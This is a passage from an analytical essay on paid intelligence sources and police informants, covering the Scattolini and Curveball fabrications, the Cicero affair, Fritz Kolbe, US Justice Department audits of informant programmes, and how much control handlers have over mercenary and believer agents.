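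Money explains most of what Scattolini did. He needed an income after losing his job, he sold to whoever was buying, and he changed his subjects to suit the customer. His reports show no sign of a political cause. Money doesn't explain why the OSS believed him, but the reports had won its intelligence branch the president's attention, so the branch's officers, like Scattolini, had something to lose if the reports turned out to be false.

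### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told the BND, the German foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on the project. The BND shared his information with the Americans, who knew him by the code name Curveball. His story led to more than a hundred intelligence reports.

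A presidential commission examined the affair in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. Virtually everything the American agencies believed about the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. The Defense Department officers who distributed his reports took no responsibility for vetting him, and CIA analysts gave them too much weight because the reports matched what the analysts already believed. In October 2002 the agencies stated in a formal estimate that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Serious doubts about Curveball spread inside the agencies over the following months. Nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about these doubts, though he was trying to remove questionable material from the speech he gave to the United Nations in February 2003. The United States invaded Iraq the next month, and investigators found no mobile laboratories.

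The CIA did not get to question Curveball directly until March 2004. By then, investigators had learned that he lost his job in Iraq in 1995, around the time he claimed the project had started. Even before the war, satellite pictures had shown a wall across the route he said the trucks used to enter one building, but analysts supposed that the Iraqis had put it up to deceive them.

It is hard to say how far money explains Curveball's lies. He received asylum and later a stipend from the BND. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He gave that explanation long afterward, and it makes him look better than greed would, so it deserves the same caution as the motives convicted spies give after arrest. But it is plausible, since many Iraqi exiles wanted Saddam gone.

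Unfortunately, both motives would have led him to tell the same lie. A story about hidden biological weapons was the one most likely to damage the regime and to make a Western service look after him. Asylum was probably worth more to him than any payment for a single report. In the model, his *f* was small and his *V* was very large. Because he had no access, the large *V* gave him a reason to start lying and to keep lying. Most likely, he wanted both to damage the regime and to gain asylum, and cash alone explains much less of his behaviour than of Scattolini's. A handler who looked only for greed could easily have failed to notice that he was lying.

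### Fabricators and dangles

Unlike a fabricator, who lies on his own account, a dangle hands over material chosen by the service that sent him. The KGB used one to help protect Aldrich Ames. In 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB counterintelligence officer, approached the CIA's station chief in Moscow and offered to spy. He supplied genuine KGB material along with false explanations of how the CIA had lost its Soviet sources. The CIA reportedly paid him about $1 million. In 1990 it arranged to smuggle him out of the country, but he never turned up.

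The model is little use against someone like Zhomov. He did not have to work for true reports, because the KGB chose them for him, and he did not depend on his American income. The KGB would have considered the operation a success even if the CIA had paid him nothing, as long as the CIA stopped looking for a traitor in its own ranks.

The content of the reports is a better clue to whether a source is a fabricator or a dangle. A fabricator tends to write whatever sells, so his subjects follow the buyer's questions, as Scattolini's did. A dangle's reports usually stand up to checking, but they give away little that matters to his own side and keep leading the buyer towards the same conclusion.

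Some cases could involve both invention and deception by another country. At the Vienna lunch in 1953, the CIA officer suggested that the Soviets might be letting Urban's people collect their waste paper, or planting it, to build a channel for later deception. The British contact thought a waste-paper operation was too low-level and too loosely run for that. He may have been right, but a group that sells anything it is given could pass on another country's deception without knowing it.

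### Five checks and what they miss

**Access.** A handler should begin by asking how the source could know what he reports. This takes little effort, and it would have exposed both Scattolini and Curveball if anyone had insisted on an answer. Middlemen make the check much harder, because the buyer never meets the person who claims to have seen the document. Angleton wanted direct contact with Scattolini to turn him into a double agent, but a few meetings might also have shown whether he had access. The check misses sources who have real access and invent anyway, perhaps because they have run out of material, as well as dangles such as Zhomov, who had excellent access.

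**Independent confirmation.** The next step is to compare the reports with those of someone who observes the same events independently. Angleton did this well with Italian naval intelligence, which officially shared information with him. One of its younger officers, a republican who apparently took no pay, secretly gave him separate reports. These confirmed that the service's leaders were actively supporting the monarchy, and Angleton grew more cautious about the political intelligence those leaders sent him. He had no such second source for the Vatican. An intelligence service that always insists on confirmation, however, will turn away some genuine sellers.

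A handler can test a source by asking about something the service already knows. The test works best if the source has no idea that the service knows it. In 1960, Edward Allen, the CIA's chief of economic research, described a similar test of official Soviet statistics in the agency's *Studies in Intelligence*. The Germans had captured a secret 750-page Soviet economic plan for 1941, which the Americans later recovered. Apart from minor discrepancies, its figures matched the ones Moscow had published.

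A correct answer is evidence only for the facts it covers. Scattolini worked from a published list of papal audiences and invented the conversations, so anyone who checked whether a certain bishop had seen the pope that day would have found that he had. A dangle, whose own service sent him to be recruited, will pass such checks even more easily because that service can supply him with correct answers.

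**Shared origins.** Before treating reports as confirming each other, an analyst needs to know whether they come from the same person. Comparing the texts can be enough to tell, as it was when Angleton checked his Vatican reports against the intelligence branch's. Readers can also mistake a series of reports from a single source for confirmation. *Case Study* found that the president's daily intelligence briefings gave an impression of growing evidence on Iraq even though several items came from one source.

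In 1957 the Intelligence Advisory Committee drew up a register meant to identify sources used by more than one agency without revealing who they were. Each agency would submit a source's date and place of birth, base country and status, but not his name. If two entries had the same birth details, the CIA would tell both agencies. Withholding names protected real sources, but the register would miss a fabricator already listed if he returned with false papers or sold his reports through a new middleman.

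**The burn notice.** Once a service is sure that a source is a fabricator, it can warn others with a burn notice. Under the 1957 procedures, the CIA would send one to American agencies and friendly foreign services if the fabricator seemed likely to keep selling. The notice makes it harder for him to replace a lost customer, so he loses more by being caught. It doesn't prevent a buyer from using him anyway, since the procedures let an agency register a source as active even after reading the warning. A mistaken notice could also make an honest source lose all his customers.

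Warning people about a fabricator does not withdraw the reports he has already sold. A February 1953 draft addressed this by requiring a list of every report based on a dropped fabricator's information, with serial numbers, dates and subjects. The agencies did not approve that draft, and the 1957 procedures left the list out. Almost fifty years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed a report on Iraq from a source other than Curveball, then learned that the source was a fabricator but did not make sure that the report was withdrawn. His information went into the October 2002 estimate and into Powell's speech, almost a year after he had been officially discredited. The commission blamed both the agency and the lack of any general rule that reports from a fabricator must be recalled or reissued.

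## Distrusting a genuine seller: the Cicero affair

An intelligence service that has bought invented reports has good reason to be suspicious, but suspicion can also lead it to waste a genuine source. Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in neutral Turkey, sold the Germans genuine British documents in 1943 and 1944. They paid him a fortune, much of it in forged banknotes, and made little use of the documents.

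### The valet's offer

The ambassador, Sir Hughe Knatchbull-Hugessen, often took secret papers home from the embassy in Ankara. Bazna copied the key to the ambassador's document box and photographed the papers while Sir Hughe slept, bathed or played the piano. On 26 October 1943 Bazna went to the German Embassy and asked for £20,000 for two rolls of film. A member of the staff there, Albert Jenke, had once employed him as a valet and sacked him for reading his letters.

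Jenke's wife sent for Ludwig Moyzisch, who represented the SD, the SS intelligence service, at the embassy. In Bell's popular account, Moyzisch called the price exorbitant, and Bazna smiled and said he could find other buyers. The Germans paid, and their ambassador, Franz von Papen, gave Bazna the code name Cicero. Over the next few months Bazna received about £300,000, or $1.2 million at the wartime exchange rate, which would be more than $20 million today.

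Bazna told Moyzisch that he hated the British because one of them had killed his father, but his father had died peacefully in bed. Richard Wires, who wrote the standard history of the case, concluded that Bazna simply wanted money. Bazna's lie about his motive made Moyzisch sceptical, but the documents were genuine.

### How the leak came out

The Allies learned about Cicero from several sources at once. Quibble's *Alias George Wood*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes a telegram in which Papen reported a new walk-in called Cicero. Fritz Kolbe, a German Foreign Ministry official, secretly brought the telegram to the Americans in Switzerland in December 1943. The Americans passed it to the British, who took almost a month to ask for its exact wording.

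Moyzisch's secretary, Nele Kapp, was also helping the Americans. She reported that on certain days a man calling himself Cicero would phone, Moyzisch would get very excited, and everyone had to leave the code room. Moyzisch later blamed her for the end of the operation, and Heatts, in *Footnote to Cicero*, largely agrees with him. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because Bazna gave notice in January 1944 and probably stopped selling by the end of February, while Kapp was still at her desk in March. New alarms at the British Embassy had already made Bazna's work much harder.

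Specialists disagree about who warned the British. In *The Secret War*, a review of a book by Max Hastings, West (2016) points out that MI5, the British security service, had evidence of the leak from decrypted German messages in January 1944. He rejects Hastings's story that President Roosevelt told Churchill. But Churchill's files contain a telegram about the leak from Roosevelt, dated 15 January, five days before the diary entry West relies on. The British probably had both warnings.

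The British tried to catch the spy by planting a false Cabinet paper, but he didn't take it. West doubts that this happened too, but The National Archives' catalogue entry for the Foreign Office file, *"Cicero", Turkish valet of Sir Hughe Knatchbull-Hugessen, HM Ambassador in Ankara*, lists a "forged Cabinet paper for use as bait". Bazna left his job without trouble, and the British identified him only after the war.

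### Paid in forged pounds

According to *On the Trail of Nazi Counterfeiters* (Ruffner, 2002), the SS forced about 140 Jewish prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to forge documents and British banknotes. They reportedly printed £134 million in under two years, though the prisoner who kept the books thought only a tenth of it was usable. Estimates of the forged share of Bazna's pay range from about half to most of it. Even if all of it was forged, he received only about 2% of the usable notes.

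A large payment is normally some evidence that the buyer believes the material is genuine, but here it is poor evidence because the forged notes cost the SS so little. The forgeries do not show that the Germans distrusted Bazna either, since the SS also used them to pay other agents abroad. The main risk of paying him with forgeries was that he would find out while he was still useful and stop work or take his film to someone else.

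Cicero learned that most of his notes were forgeries only after the war, when he put his savings into building a hotel and the Bank of England identified them. He spent some time in prison, and much of his remaining money went to people he had paid with forged notes. He asked the West German government to replace the forgeries with real money, but it never did. He ended up as a night watchman in Munich, where he died in 1970. Sources need to know whether the money is real as well as whether they will get paid, and they cannot easily ask a bank to check cash from a foreign embassy.

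### Why the Germans doubted him

£20,000 was a startling demand from a servant, but the Germans could infer little from it, because a greedy thief would ask for a lot and so would a British plant posing as one. The price also gave them little reason to refuse once the SS could pay in forged banknotes.

Bazna delivered a steady stream of important papers in unusually clear photographs, and his English was poor, so the Germans wondered whether he worked alone. Their experts studied 112 of the pictures and decided that one man could have taken them. Then a picture arrived that showed his fingers and signet ring, and an investigator concluded that someone had helped him with at least that one. The Germans never identified a helper, although one of his lovers, a nursemaid in a British diplomat's household, passed him useful information. It was sensible to ask whether he had help, but an accomplice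 would not have proved that the British were behind him.

The Germans' best reason to doubt Bazna was that he might be a British plant. The British were already running several double agents, including Juan Pujol ("Garbo") and Dušan Popov ("Tricycle"), whom the Germans paid large sums for false information. The Germans were right to expect a British deception, but they trusted Pujol and Popov and doubted Bazna.

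Papen and the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, disliked each other, and Moyzisch worked for the SD, which neither man controlled. A success for Cicero was therefore a success for Ribbentrop's rivals. According to Boyd's review of Wires's book, Wires argues that the Germans failed to use the material because Hitler's subordinates were competing viciously for power and Hitler rejected any document that forecast a German defeat. Winks (2002), reviewing the same book in *The Cicero Spy Affair*, praises this explanation.

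Heatts puts more weight on distrust and writes that the operation ended before the Germans were convinced. Her article relies on the memoir of Moyzisch, who had bought the documents and had an obvious interest in blaming sceptics in Berlin. Wires's explanation seems stronger. The first photographs reached Hitler quickly, so doubts about the source did not keep them from him. Even proof of Bazna's honesty would not have changed Ribbentrop's dislike of Papen or Hitler's refusal to accept bad news.

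### How far a confirmation should move a buyer

Some of Bazna's documents mentioned coming Allied air raids in the Balkans. The raids took place on the expected date, which improved his reputation.

Suppose the buyer begins by thinking that a seller is as likely to be genuine as to be a plant. A genuine seller's document proves true 95% of the time, and a plant's proves true 30% of the time. (The numbers are only illustrative.) By Bayes' rule, after one document proves true, the probability that the seller is genuine is

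0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

After two, it is

0.95² ÷ (0.95² + 0.30²) = 91%

This assumes that the two documents are separate tests, and that the other side is reluctant to give away true information. But a service planning a major deception may hand over a great deal of it, so that the buyer will believe the one lie that matters. The more true documents a plant supplies, the less each confirmation is worth:

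| Documents that proved true | Plant's documents are true 30% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 70% | 50% |

In the last column, the buyer learns nothing however many documents he checks. An accurate warning of an air raid is good evidence that a source is genuine only if the British would not have risked their aircrews to make a false source credible.

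The buyer can learn more by asking what the other side would lose if he believed the document. Suppose that 20% of a genuine seller's documents would seriously harm the other side, but only 2% of a plant's would, because the other side screens them. A single harmful document then raises the probability that the seller is genuine from 50% to 91%. Bazna looked genuine by this test, because his papers described how the British meant to bring Turkey into the war, and the Germans could use that against them immediately.

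### What the documents gave away about Overlord

Overlord was the code name for the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944. Winks writes that the Germans first came across the word in Bazna's material but did not pursue it. One British document contained instructions for the ambassador to ask for Turkish air bases, in order to keep threatening the Germans from the eastern Mediterranean until Overlord began. A careful reader could have worked out that Overlord was the main operation and would happen somewhere else.

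Bazna never photographed the invasion plans, and his documents did not contain the place or date of the Allied landings. Early accounts claimed much more. The Kirkus Reviews notice of Moyzisch's memoir credited Cicero with "the details" of the operation.

Even if the Germans had believed Bazna, they would therefore not have learned from him to defend Normandy. Hitler also seems to have needed little help to expect an invasion in the west. In December 1943, he took some of the Cicero material into a conference and predicted one for the following spring. But he expected attacks elsewhere too, perhaps in Norway or the Balkans. If he had accepted that the threat from the eastern Mediterranean was largely for show, he could have moved troops from the Balkans to France. This deception was probably the most damaging thing to the Allies that he could have learned about from Bazna, though nobody can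 know whether he would have acted on it.

Heatts goes too far in claiming that the Germans never used the information. Papen knew how the British were pressing Turkey to join the war, and he threatened that Germany would destroy Istanbul and Izmir if Turkey did. This helped delay Turkey's entry, although the Turks had their own reasons to stay out and did not declare war until February 1945. Still, Winks rejects Wires's verdict that Bazna was the greatest spy of the war, and the limited use of his material supports Winks.

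### Was he working for the British?

Sir Stewart Menzies, the wartime head of MI6, said late in life that Cicero had been under British control. The writer Anthony Cave Brown argued the same in *Bodyguard of Lies*, a book that Hastings calls largely a work of fiction. Menzies was in a position to know, but he had a reason to present an embarrassing leak as a triumph.

The British records fit a real leak much better than a double-agent operation. Officials set a trap for the spy and formally reprimanded the ambassador in August 1945. The National Archives' *Cicero 19*, which describes MI5's file on the case, shows that MI5 pieced the story together afterwards from interrogations of German prisoners. MI6 could have hidden a double agent from MI5 and the Foreign Office, but it would also have had to let him sell papers that weakened British policy in Turkey. Boyd reports that Wires firmly concluded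 that Bazna was not a double agent.

The memoirs also need careful reading. Moyzisch published his in 1950 and Bazna in 1962, and both contain factual errors. Each man was selling his story, and Bazna badly needed money.

### Fritz Kolbe, who asked for no fee

Comparing Cicero with Kolbe is one way to test whether payment caused the distrust. Kolbe screened incoming telegrams for a senior official at the German Foreign Ministry, and he wanted the Nazis overthrown. When he came to Bern as a courier in August 1943, a friend approached the British legation, but officials turned the friend away. Allen Dulles, who ran the local OSS station, agreed to see Kolbe. Kolbe brought 16 telegrams and never wanted money, though in May 1944 he asked for coffee and cigarettes if the Americans were pleased with his work.

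Kolbe's material met much the same suspicions as Bazna's. Officials in London and Washington thought it too good to be true and worried that the Germans wanted the Americans to send the telegrams on in code, which might help German codebreakers who already knew the text. By November the British accepted that the documents were authentic but suspected that they were "genuine fakes", true papers meant to prepare for a major deception. Someone even found that a Captain Kolbe had been involved with false reports in 1924.

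West argues that Claude Dansey, a senior MI6 officer, had a different reason for opposing the use of Kolbe. If the Germans caught Kolbe, they might change their ciphers, which the British were reading. That may well explain Dansey's attitude, but Quibble's account shows that other British officials did fear a deception.

Checking Kolbe's reports did not settle whether he was genuine. By April 1944 the British had surveyed all his earlier reports and found only 4% of them inaccurate, but a grand deception would also have begun with accurate reports. In March Colonel Alfred McCormack of US Army intelligence had seized on a report about German plans to blow up the bridges in Rome as the first false one. Dulles argued more persuasively that the invasion was close, so if the Germans had been saving up a great lie, Kolbe's latest delivery would have been the time to use it.

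That delivery included reports by German attachés who had toured Japanese-held territory. These finally persuaded McCormack's branch, and in May, almost nine months after Kolbe's first visit, it began sending his material to eleven senior officers. In February 1945, Dulles was still complaining that antagonism and odd procedures in Washington kept the material from being fully used.

So a service can distrust an excellent source who asks for nothing, and rivalry can waste his work. Payment may still have made the Germans somewhat warier of Bazna, and one comparison between different services in different countries cannot rule that out. But they took him on faster than the Allies accepted Kolbe. Nine days after Bazna named his price, Papen had given him a code name and was sending Moyzisch to Berlin to report on him in person.

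## Paid informants in police work

Police forces also pay for secrets, and outsiders can examine what they buy more easily than what an intelligence service buys. A confidential informant, someone who secretly gives information to the police, may later have to testify, and a defence lawyer can then question the informant under oath. Police can also check many tips quickly, for example by searching a car the same afternoon.

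The best records come from three agencies of the US Justice Department: the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the FBI, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has audited all three agencies' informant programmes.

### Cash, commissions and leniency

The DEA pays informants for information and services during an investigation, and it can add a reward when the undercover stage ends. It also pays informants a share of forfeitures, which are money and property that the government takes because of a link to crime. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Management and Oversight* (2016), an informant whose original information clearly led to a forfeiture can receive 25% of the proceeds or $500,000, whichever is less.

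An informant can earn more from a few large rewards than from years of ordinary pay. Carlos Sagastume, who posed as a Colombian rebel buying weapons and helped convict the arms dealer Viktor Bout, earned about $9 million in 15 years, according to the ABA Journal's *DEA Informant Who Helped Convict Russian Arms Dealer Has Earned $9M*. Two rewards made up $7.5 million of that. He earned $1.6 million for his work on 150 other investigations, an average of about $11,000 each.

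Many informants work in the hope of a lighter sentence or no charges, rather than for money. The table uses the auditors' figures for DEA informants in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. These figures are approximate because they come from a DEA database that the auditors found incomplete.

| Type of informant | Active | Paid | Total paid | Average per paid informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | 4,566 | 2,840 | $77.9 million | $27,400 |
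| Restricted use (background calls for closer supervision) | 5,458 | 3,470 | $52.4 million | $15,100 |
| Defendant (under arrest or liable to prosecution) | 6,144 | 1,383 | $3.2 million | $2,300 |
| Limited use (mostly "tipsters") | 699 | 477 | $26.8 million | $56,200 |
| Protected name (exposure would be unusually dangerous) | 72 | 39 | $3.3 million | $85,700 |
| More than one type | 1,786 | 1,330 | $73.8 million | $55,500 |
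| All, including one unclassified | 18,726 | 9,540 | $237.5 million | $24,900 |

Defendants were the largest group of informants, and more than three-quarters of them received no cash. Most were presumably working for leniency. Avoiding ten years in prison may be worth more to an informant than any reward the DEA would pay, but leniency doesn't appear in the payment records, so anyone relying on those alone would mistake these informants for volunteers.

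The 18,726 informants were not all active at once. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives said at a 2017 hearing that more than 6,000 informants were working for the DEA and ATF at any one time.

### What the rules require

The Attorney General's guidelines set minimum standards for the whole department, and each agency adds its own. ATF's rules, described in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Management* (2017), follow an informant from recruitment to dismissal:

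1. Before using him, an agent looks into his background, his motive and his relationships with the suspects. The informant signs an agreement that he is not an ATF employee and may not break the law without specific permission.
2. Every 90 days the agent reviews what he has contributed.
3. Twice a year the agent reports on his criminal history, his cases and his pay, and managers decide whether to keep him.
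4. After six years in a row, senior ATF and Justice Department officials review whether he should continue.
5. If he knowingly supplies important false information, ATF records that it removed him "for cause", so that nobody uses him again. This does much the same job inside the agency as a burn notice does between agencies.

Most ATF payments to informants are for "subsistence", which covers an informant's expenses and time, up to $200 a day. A local office can approve a reward of up to $25,000, but a larger one needs approval from headquarters. A senior headquarters official must also agree before an informant receives more than $100,000 in a year or $200,000 in his lifetime, so someone has to keep track of his total pay.

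The DEA requires a prosecutor's agreement before it uses a defendant as an informant. It supervises limited-use informants least because it assumes that they volunteer information without direction and that agents can confirm it independently. These informants are not expected to have to testify.

### What the auditors found

ATF was spending about $4.35 million a year on informants and had 1,855 active ones in January 2016, but it could not say how many people had received the money. Auditors tried to match the payments in its files for five informants and succeeded for only one. Payment records were kept in separate paper files for each investigation, and fewer than half of the entries in the national database included any payment information. New entries also overwrote old ones, so users could not look up an informant's earlier history.

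The auditors had not looked for cases in which ATF gave a court the wrong payment figures, and knew of none. But they were worried enough about the possibility to send ATF a separate warning before finishing the audit.

At the DEA, which spent more than ten times as much, the auditors found improper payments. The agency took back an informant who had given false testimony in trials and depositions. Over about five years, 13 field offices used this informant and paid $469,158, including more than $61,000 after the DEA had dropped the informant again for lying to a prosecutor. The auditors estimated that the DEA may have paid $9.4 million to more than 800 informants it had deactivated, though they did not examine each payment.

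Limited-use informants were among the best paid. One airline employee received more than $600,000 in under four years, and a parcel company employee received more than $1 million in five years. Agents told some of them what to look for and asked for entire passenger lists almost daily, which seems to conflict with the rule that they act without direction. The DEA also paid two employees of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, more than $860,000 for information it could have got for free.

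Some informants recruited helpers of their own. The DEA sometimes paid extra to cover the helpers' wages, but it had no rules for dealing with them. The KGB had a similar problem with John Walker's sub-agents.

The Los Angeles Times' *DEA criticized for lack of oversight of confidential sources* (2015) reported that the DEA had tried to stop auditors from watching its file reviews and had delayed the audit for months at a time. In their first findings that year, the auditors reported that the agency had kept using some informants for up to six years while federal authorities were investigating them.

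The FBI spent an average of $42 million a year on informants between 2012 and 2018. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) found that nearly a fifth of the informants had worked for the bureau for more than five years in a row, though the total number is blacked out in the public version. The rules call for extra checks on these long-term informants, partly because of James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster who committed murder while an FBI informant and fled after his handler tipped him off.

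The auditors found a backlog of long-serving informants waiting for these checks. When a review committee looked at one of them, it asked the FBI to drop him because he was a child sex offender. FBI officials replied that length of service was a poor guide to risk. They may be right about many informants, but a long relationship can make a handler less objective. Andres Zapata informed for the DEA from 1998 to 2020 and travelled the world partying with rogue agents, according to the Associated Press' *The informant earned millions working for the DEA. He paid no taxes* (2026). In April 2026 a judge sentenced him to time served for not paying tax on nearly $4 million of his earnings.

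### What has changed since

On paper, the three agencies appear to have dealt with the auditors' recommendations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) lists older audits with unfinished recommendations as of 31 March 2026, and the three informant audits are not among them. In October 2016, ATF introduced a database that adds up each informant's pay, and the DEA rewrote its informant rules the same year.

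In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced that prosecutors in Orange County, California, had completed an agreement to keep up their reforms on jailhouse informants. The reforms include better training, information systems and audits.

A closed recommendation is weak evidence that an agency has changed its practice. In 2015 the inspector general told the DEA to record every time its officers stopped a traveller at an airport or station and asked to talk or search a bag. The DEA designed a form and made it compulsory, and by 2022 the inspector general had closed the recommendation. In 2024, officers at several airports were not filling in the form. One supervisor said he had not known about the requirement until August of that year.

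### A share of the passengers' cash

Horowitz (2024), then the inspector general, described one of these airport teams in *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Drug Enforcement Administration's Transportation Interdiction Activities*. For several years, an airline employee sent the DEA the names of passengers who bought tickets to certain cities within 48 hours of flying. The employee received a percentage of any cash that officers seized from these passengers and the government kept, and earned tens of thousands of dollars this way.

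One morning in 2024, the employee sent five names about three hours before a flight. None of the five had a relevant criminal record. An officer stopped one of them at boarding and held the passenger's bag after being refused a search. According to the DEA, a drug-detection dog then reacted to the bag. The passenger eventually agreed to a search. It turned up nothing, and the passenger missed the flight.

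An employee who gets a share of the cash seized from passengers they name is paid a piece rate, with no penalty for being wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share is 10% and one name in 200 leads to a $20,000 seizure. Each name is then worth $10 to the employee on average, and the harm from the mistakes falls on the other 199 passengers. The employee can earn more without lying, by sending as many names as possible.

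Paying informants only for seizures protects the DEA against one kind of fraud, because a tip about an invented drug courier yields no cash to seize. But carrying cash doesn't prove that someone is a criminal. In a 2017 review, the inspector general found that the DEA's cash seizures did not always advance or relate to a criminal investigation. The employee who gave the tip would still earn a commission if the government kept the money.

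On 12 November 2024, after seeing a draft of Horowitz's memorandum, the deputy attorney general suspended most of these encounters. Officers could continue only if they were already investigating the person or the head of the DEA approved an urgent exception. The recommendation that the DEA enforce its own form was still open at the end of August 2025.

### Andrew Chambers

Andrew Chambers began working for the DEA in 1984 and became its most prolific informant. He posed as a drug dealer in stings across the country and worked on about 280 cases. Estimates of his total pay range from $1.8 million (Deseret News, *Lying informant may have wrecked DEA cases*) to $2.2 million (Los Angeles Times, *An Undercover Informant Comes Under Suspicion*, 2000).

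Chambers testified under oath at least 25 times for the DEA, and in 16 of those cases he lied about himself. He hid arrests, played down his experience as an informant and misled courts about his taxes, which made him look like a more respectable witness.

In a 157-page report, DEA investigators found that officials had ignored warnings about an informant for more than 12 years, according to *Mishandling of Informant Hurt Cases, DEA Concedes*, a newspaper story republished by the Media Awareness Project. The agency had no system for tracking informants, so agents and prosecutors in one city did not know what had happened in another. Courts dismissed charges against 12 suspected dealers, and the DEA stopped using the informant in 2000.

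AlterNet's *DEA rehires multiple perjurer informant* says the informant helped put innocent people in prison. The lies investigators counted do not establish this, because they concerned his own past rather than what the suspects had done. Some of those suspects may well have been guilty. But a court has little reason to trust testimony that nobody can check from a man who will lie under oath to protect his standing as a witness.

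AlterNet, relying on an Arizona news site, also reports that the DEA later rehired Chambers. The unnamed informant in the 2016 audit had a similar history, but the auditors' description could also fit someone else.

### Can a jury catch the lie?

The main objection to paying by results is that it gives a witness a stake in the outcome. A fee that depends on a conviction is worse in this respect than a share of seized cash, since the informant may be able to earn the fee just by sounding convincing. A flat daily fee is safer, though an informant who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the agents. Leniency raises the same problem if the prosecutor decides how much to give only after seeing how useful the testimony is.

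Defenders of these payments can reply that the jury hears about them. The defence lawyer asks the informant what he was paid and whether he has lied before, and the jurors discount his word. The police also have to back up his testimony with other evidence, such as drugs or a recording. DEA officials add that they could not enforce the drug laws without informants, many of whom would help only if paid.

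The first part of this reply depends on the jury getting accurate answers. Chambers lied about the things jurors would use to judge him, and prosecutors who did not know his record could not correct him. ATF's paper files would have made it hard to give a court a reliable total for some informants. In one DEA office, agents told the auditors that they left informants out of their reports to protect them.

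The prospect of a trial can discourage an agency from writing down its doubts about an informant. American intelligence agencies are supposed to have someone other than the handler check whether a source is reliable. DEA officials resisted such checks because they thought prosecutors would then find it harder to use the informants in court. The FBI may have had the same worry, since staff who checked its long-serving informants said they were discouraged from recording their conclusions.

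Corroboration is a stronger safeguard, but it may cover only part of what happened. A bag of drugs confirms that a sale took place, but not who suggested it or how often the suspect refused before agreeing. Recording every conversation would help with both, but an informant can choose to say some things only when nobody is recording.

Neither safeguard helps people who never go on trial. The passenger who missed a flight in 2024 faced no charge, so no jury heard how the airline employee earned a commission. Horowitz raised a different legal risk in that case. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but generally not by private citizens. If the DEA pays an airline employee for years to search booking records, a court might decide that the employee is acting for the government, and defendants could then challenge the evidence.

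### Why nobody knows how often informants are wrong

A DEA office could not calculate what share of its airline tipster's tips were good, because it kept records only of encounters that ended in a seizure. Every tip in those records therefore looked like a success. The 2016 audit found the same gap across the DEA's work at airports, stations and parcel depots, and concluded that the agency could not tell whether its informants were usually right or regularly sent agents after innocent people.

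Records of wrongful convictions have the opposite defect, because they include only failures. Researchers can count how many exonerations involved a lying informant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 did. This would mean that informants contributed to a fifth of the known mistakes, but it would not show how often informants lie. If informants had testified in 1,000 trials over the same period, the 20 known lies would affect 2% of them. If they had testified in 100,000, it would be 0.02%.

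The true rate could be much higher than either figure, because most lies may never come to light. To clear a convicted person, someone usually has to reopen the case and find new evidence, and people serving short sentences may be free before anyone tries. Exonerations also leave out false tips that led only to a pointless search or an arrest without a conviction. Exoneration cases can show that paid or favoured informants have sent innocent people to prison, and how the police came to believe them, but not how likely another informant is to tell the truth.

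An agency can better estimate how reliable its own informants are by writing down each tip before acting on it and recording the result, even when officers find nothing. The DEA's form for airport encounters would have captured some of this information if officers had filled it in.

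## Whether mercenaries are easier to control than believers

Most police informants want money or leniency, but intelligence services can sometimes choose between a mercenary and a believer, a source who spies mainly for a cause or a country. Intelligence officers disagree about which is easier to control, partly because "control" can mean four things.

| | Good control | Poor control |
|---|---|---|
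| Obedience | He does what his handler asks, even if that means waiting | He refuses tasks, misses meetings or takes forbidden risks |
| Truthfulness | He reports what he saw, heard or took | He invents, slants or holds back |
| Staying power | He keeps working while he has access | He quits, changes sides or confesses |
| Security | His conduct keeps the operation hidden | His spending, talk or carelessness gives it away |

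A source can provide reliable information and still be hard to control. Adolf Tolkachev gave the CIA genuine documents for years, but he kept taking risks that his handlers wanted him to avoid.

### What services taught their officers

Soviet doctrine favoured believers. According to The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents’ Networks* (2018), a summary of a top-secret manual from 1969, sources who shared Soviet political views were more reliable than those who worked for money. Paid sources needed constant political education, and officers could not rely on blackmailed sources at all.

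*Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (Müller-Enbergs, 2023) traces the rules of the HV A, the foreign espionage branch of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (Stasi). In 1959 the HV A warned its officers that a bought source might "change sides for more money". It told them to guard against this by collecting blackmail material on him and teaching him politics. By the 1980s it had accepted material interest as a primary motive, apparently because of its practical experience.

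Taylor and Snow take the opposite view to the Soviet manual. They argue that a relationship based on ideology or revenge is less stable because it is "not entirely under the control of the case officer". A handler can raise or withhold pay, but he can't stop his government from doing something that offends a believer.

In *Work With Walk-ins*, a lecture to his officers, Ivan Serov (1962), the head of Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), distinguished honest mercenaries from swindlers. He said that some people who disliked the Soviet Union would still work honestly for money, while swindlers would sell a secret one day and betray the buyer the next.

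None of this is strong evidence. Communist services had political reasons to rank conviction first, and Taylor and Snow offer no comparison to support their claim.

### The Stasi's own survey

The Stasi tried to measure the difference. In 1967 Manfred Hempel, a senior officer, wrote a dissertation based on a survey of informers in the Potsdam region. He compared their motives with how well they carried out tasks and kept secrets, and with their honesty, initiative and reliability.

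Informers who worked mainly under pressure did clearly worse than average. Those who worked for personal advantage also did worse, though the link was weaker. Steady conduct was most closely associated with a sense of political or moral duty.

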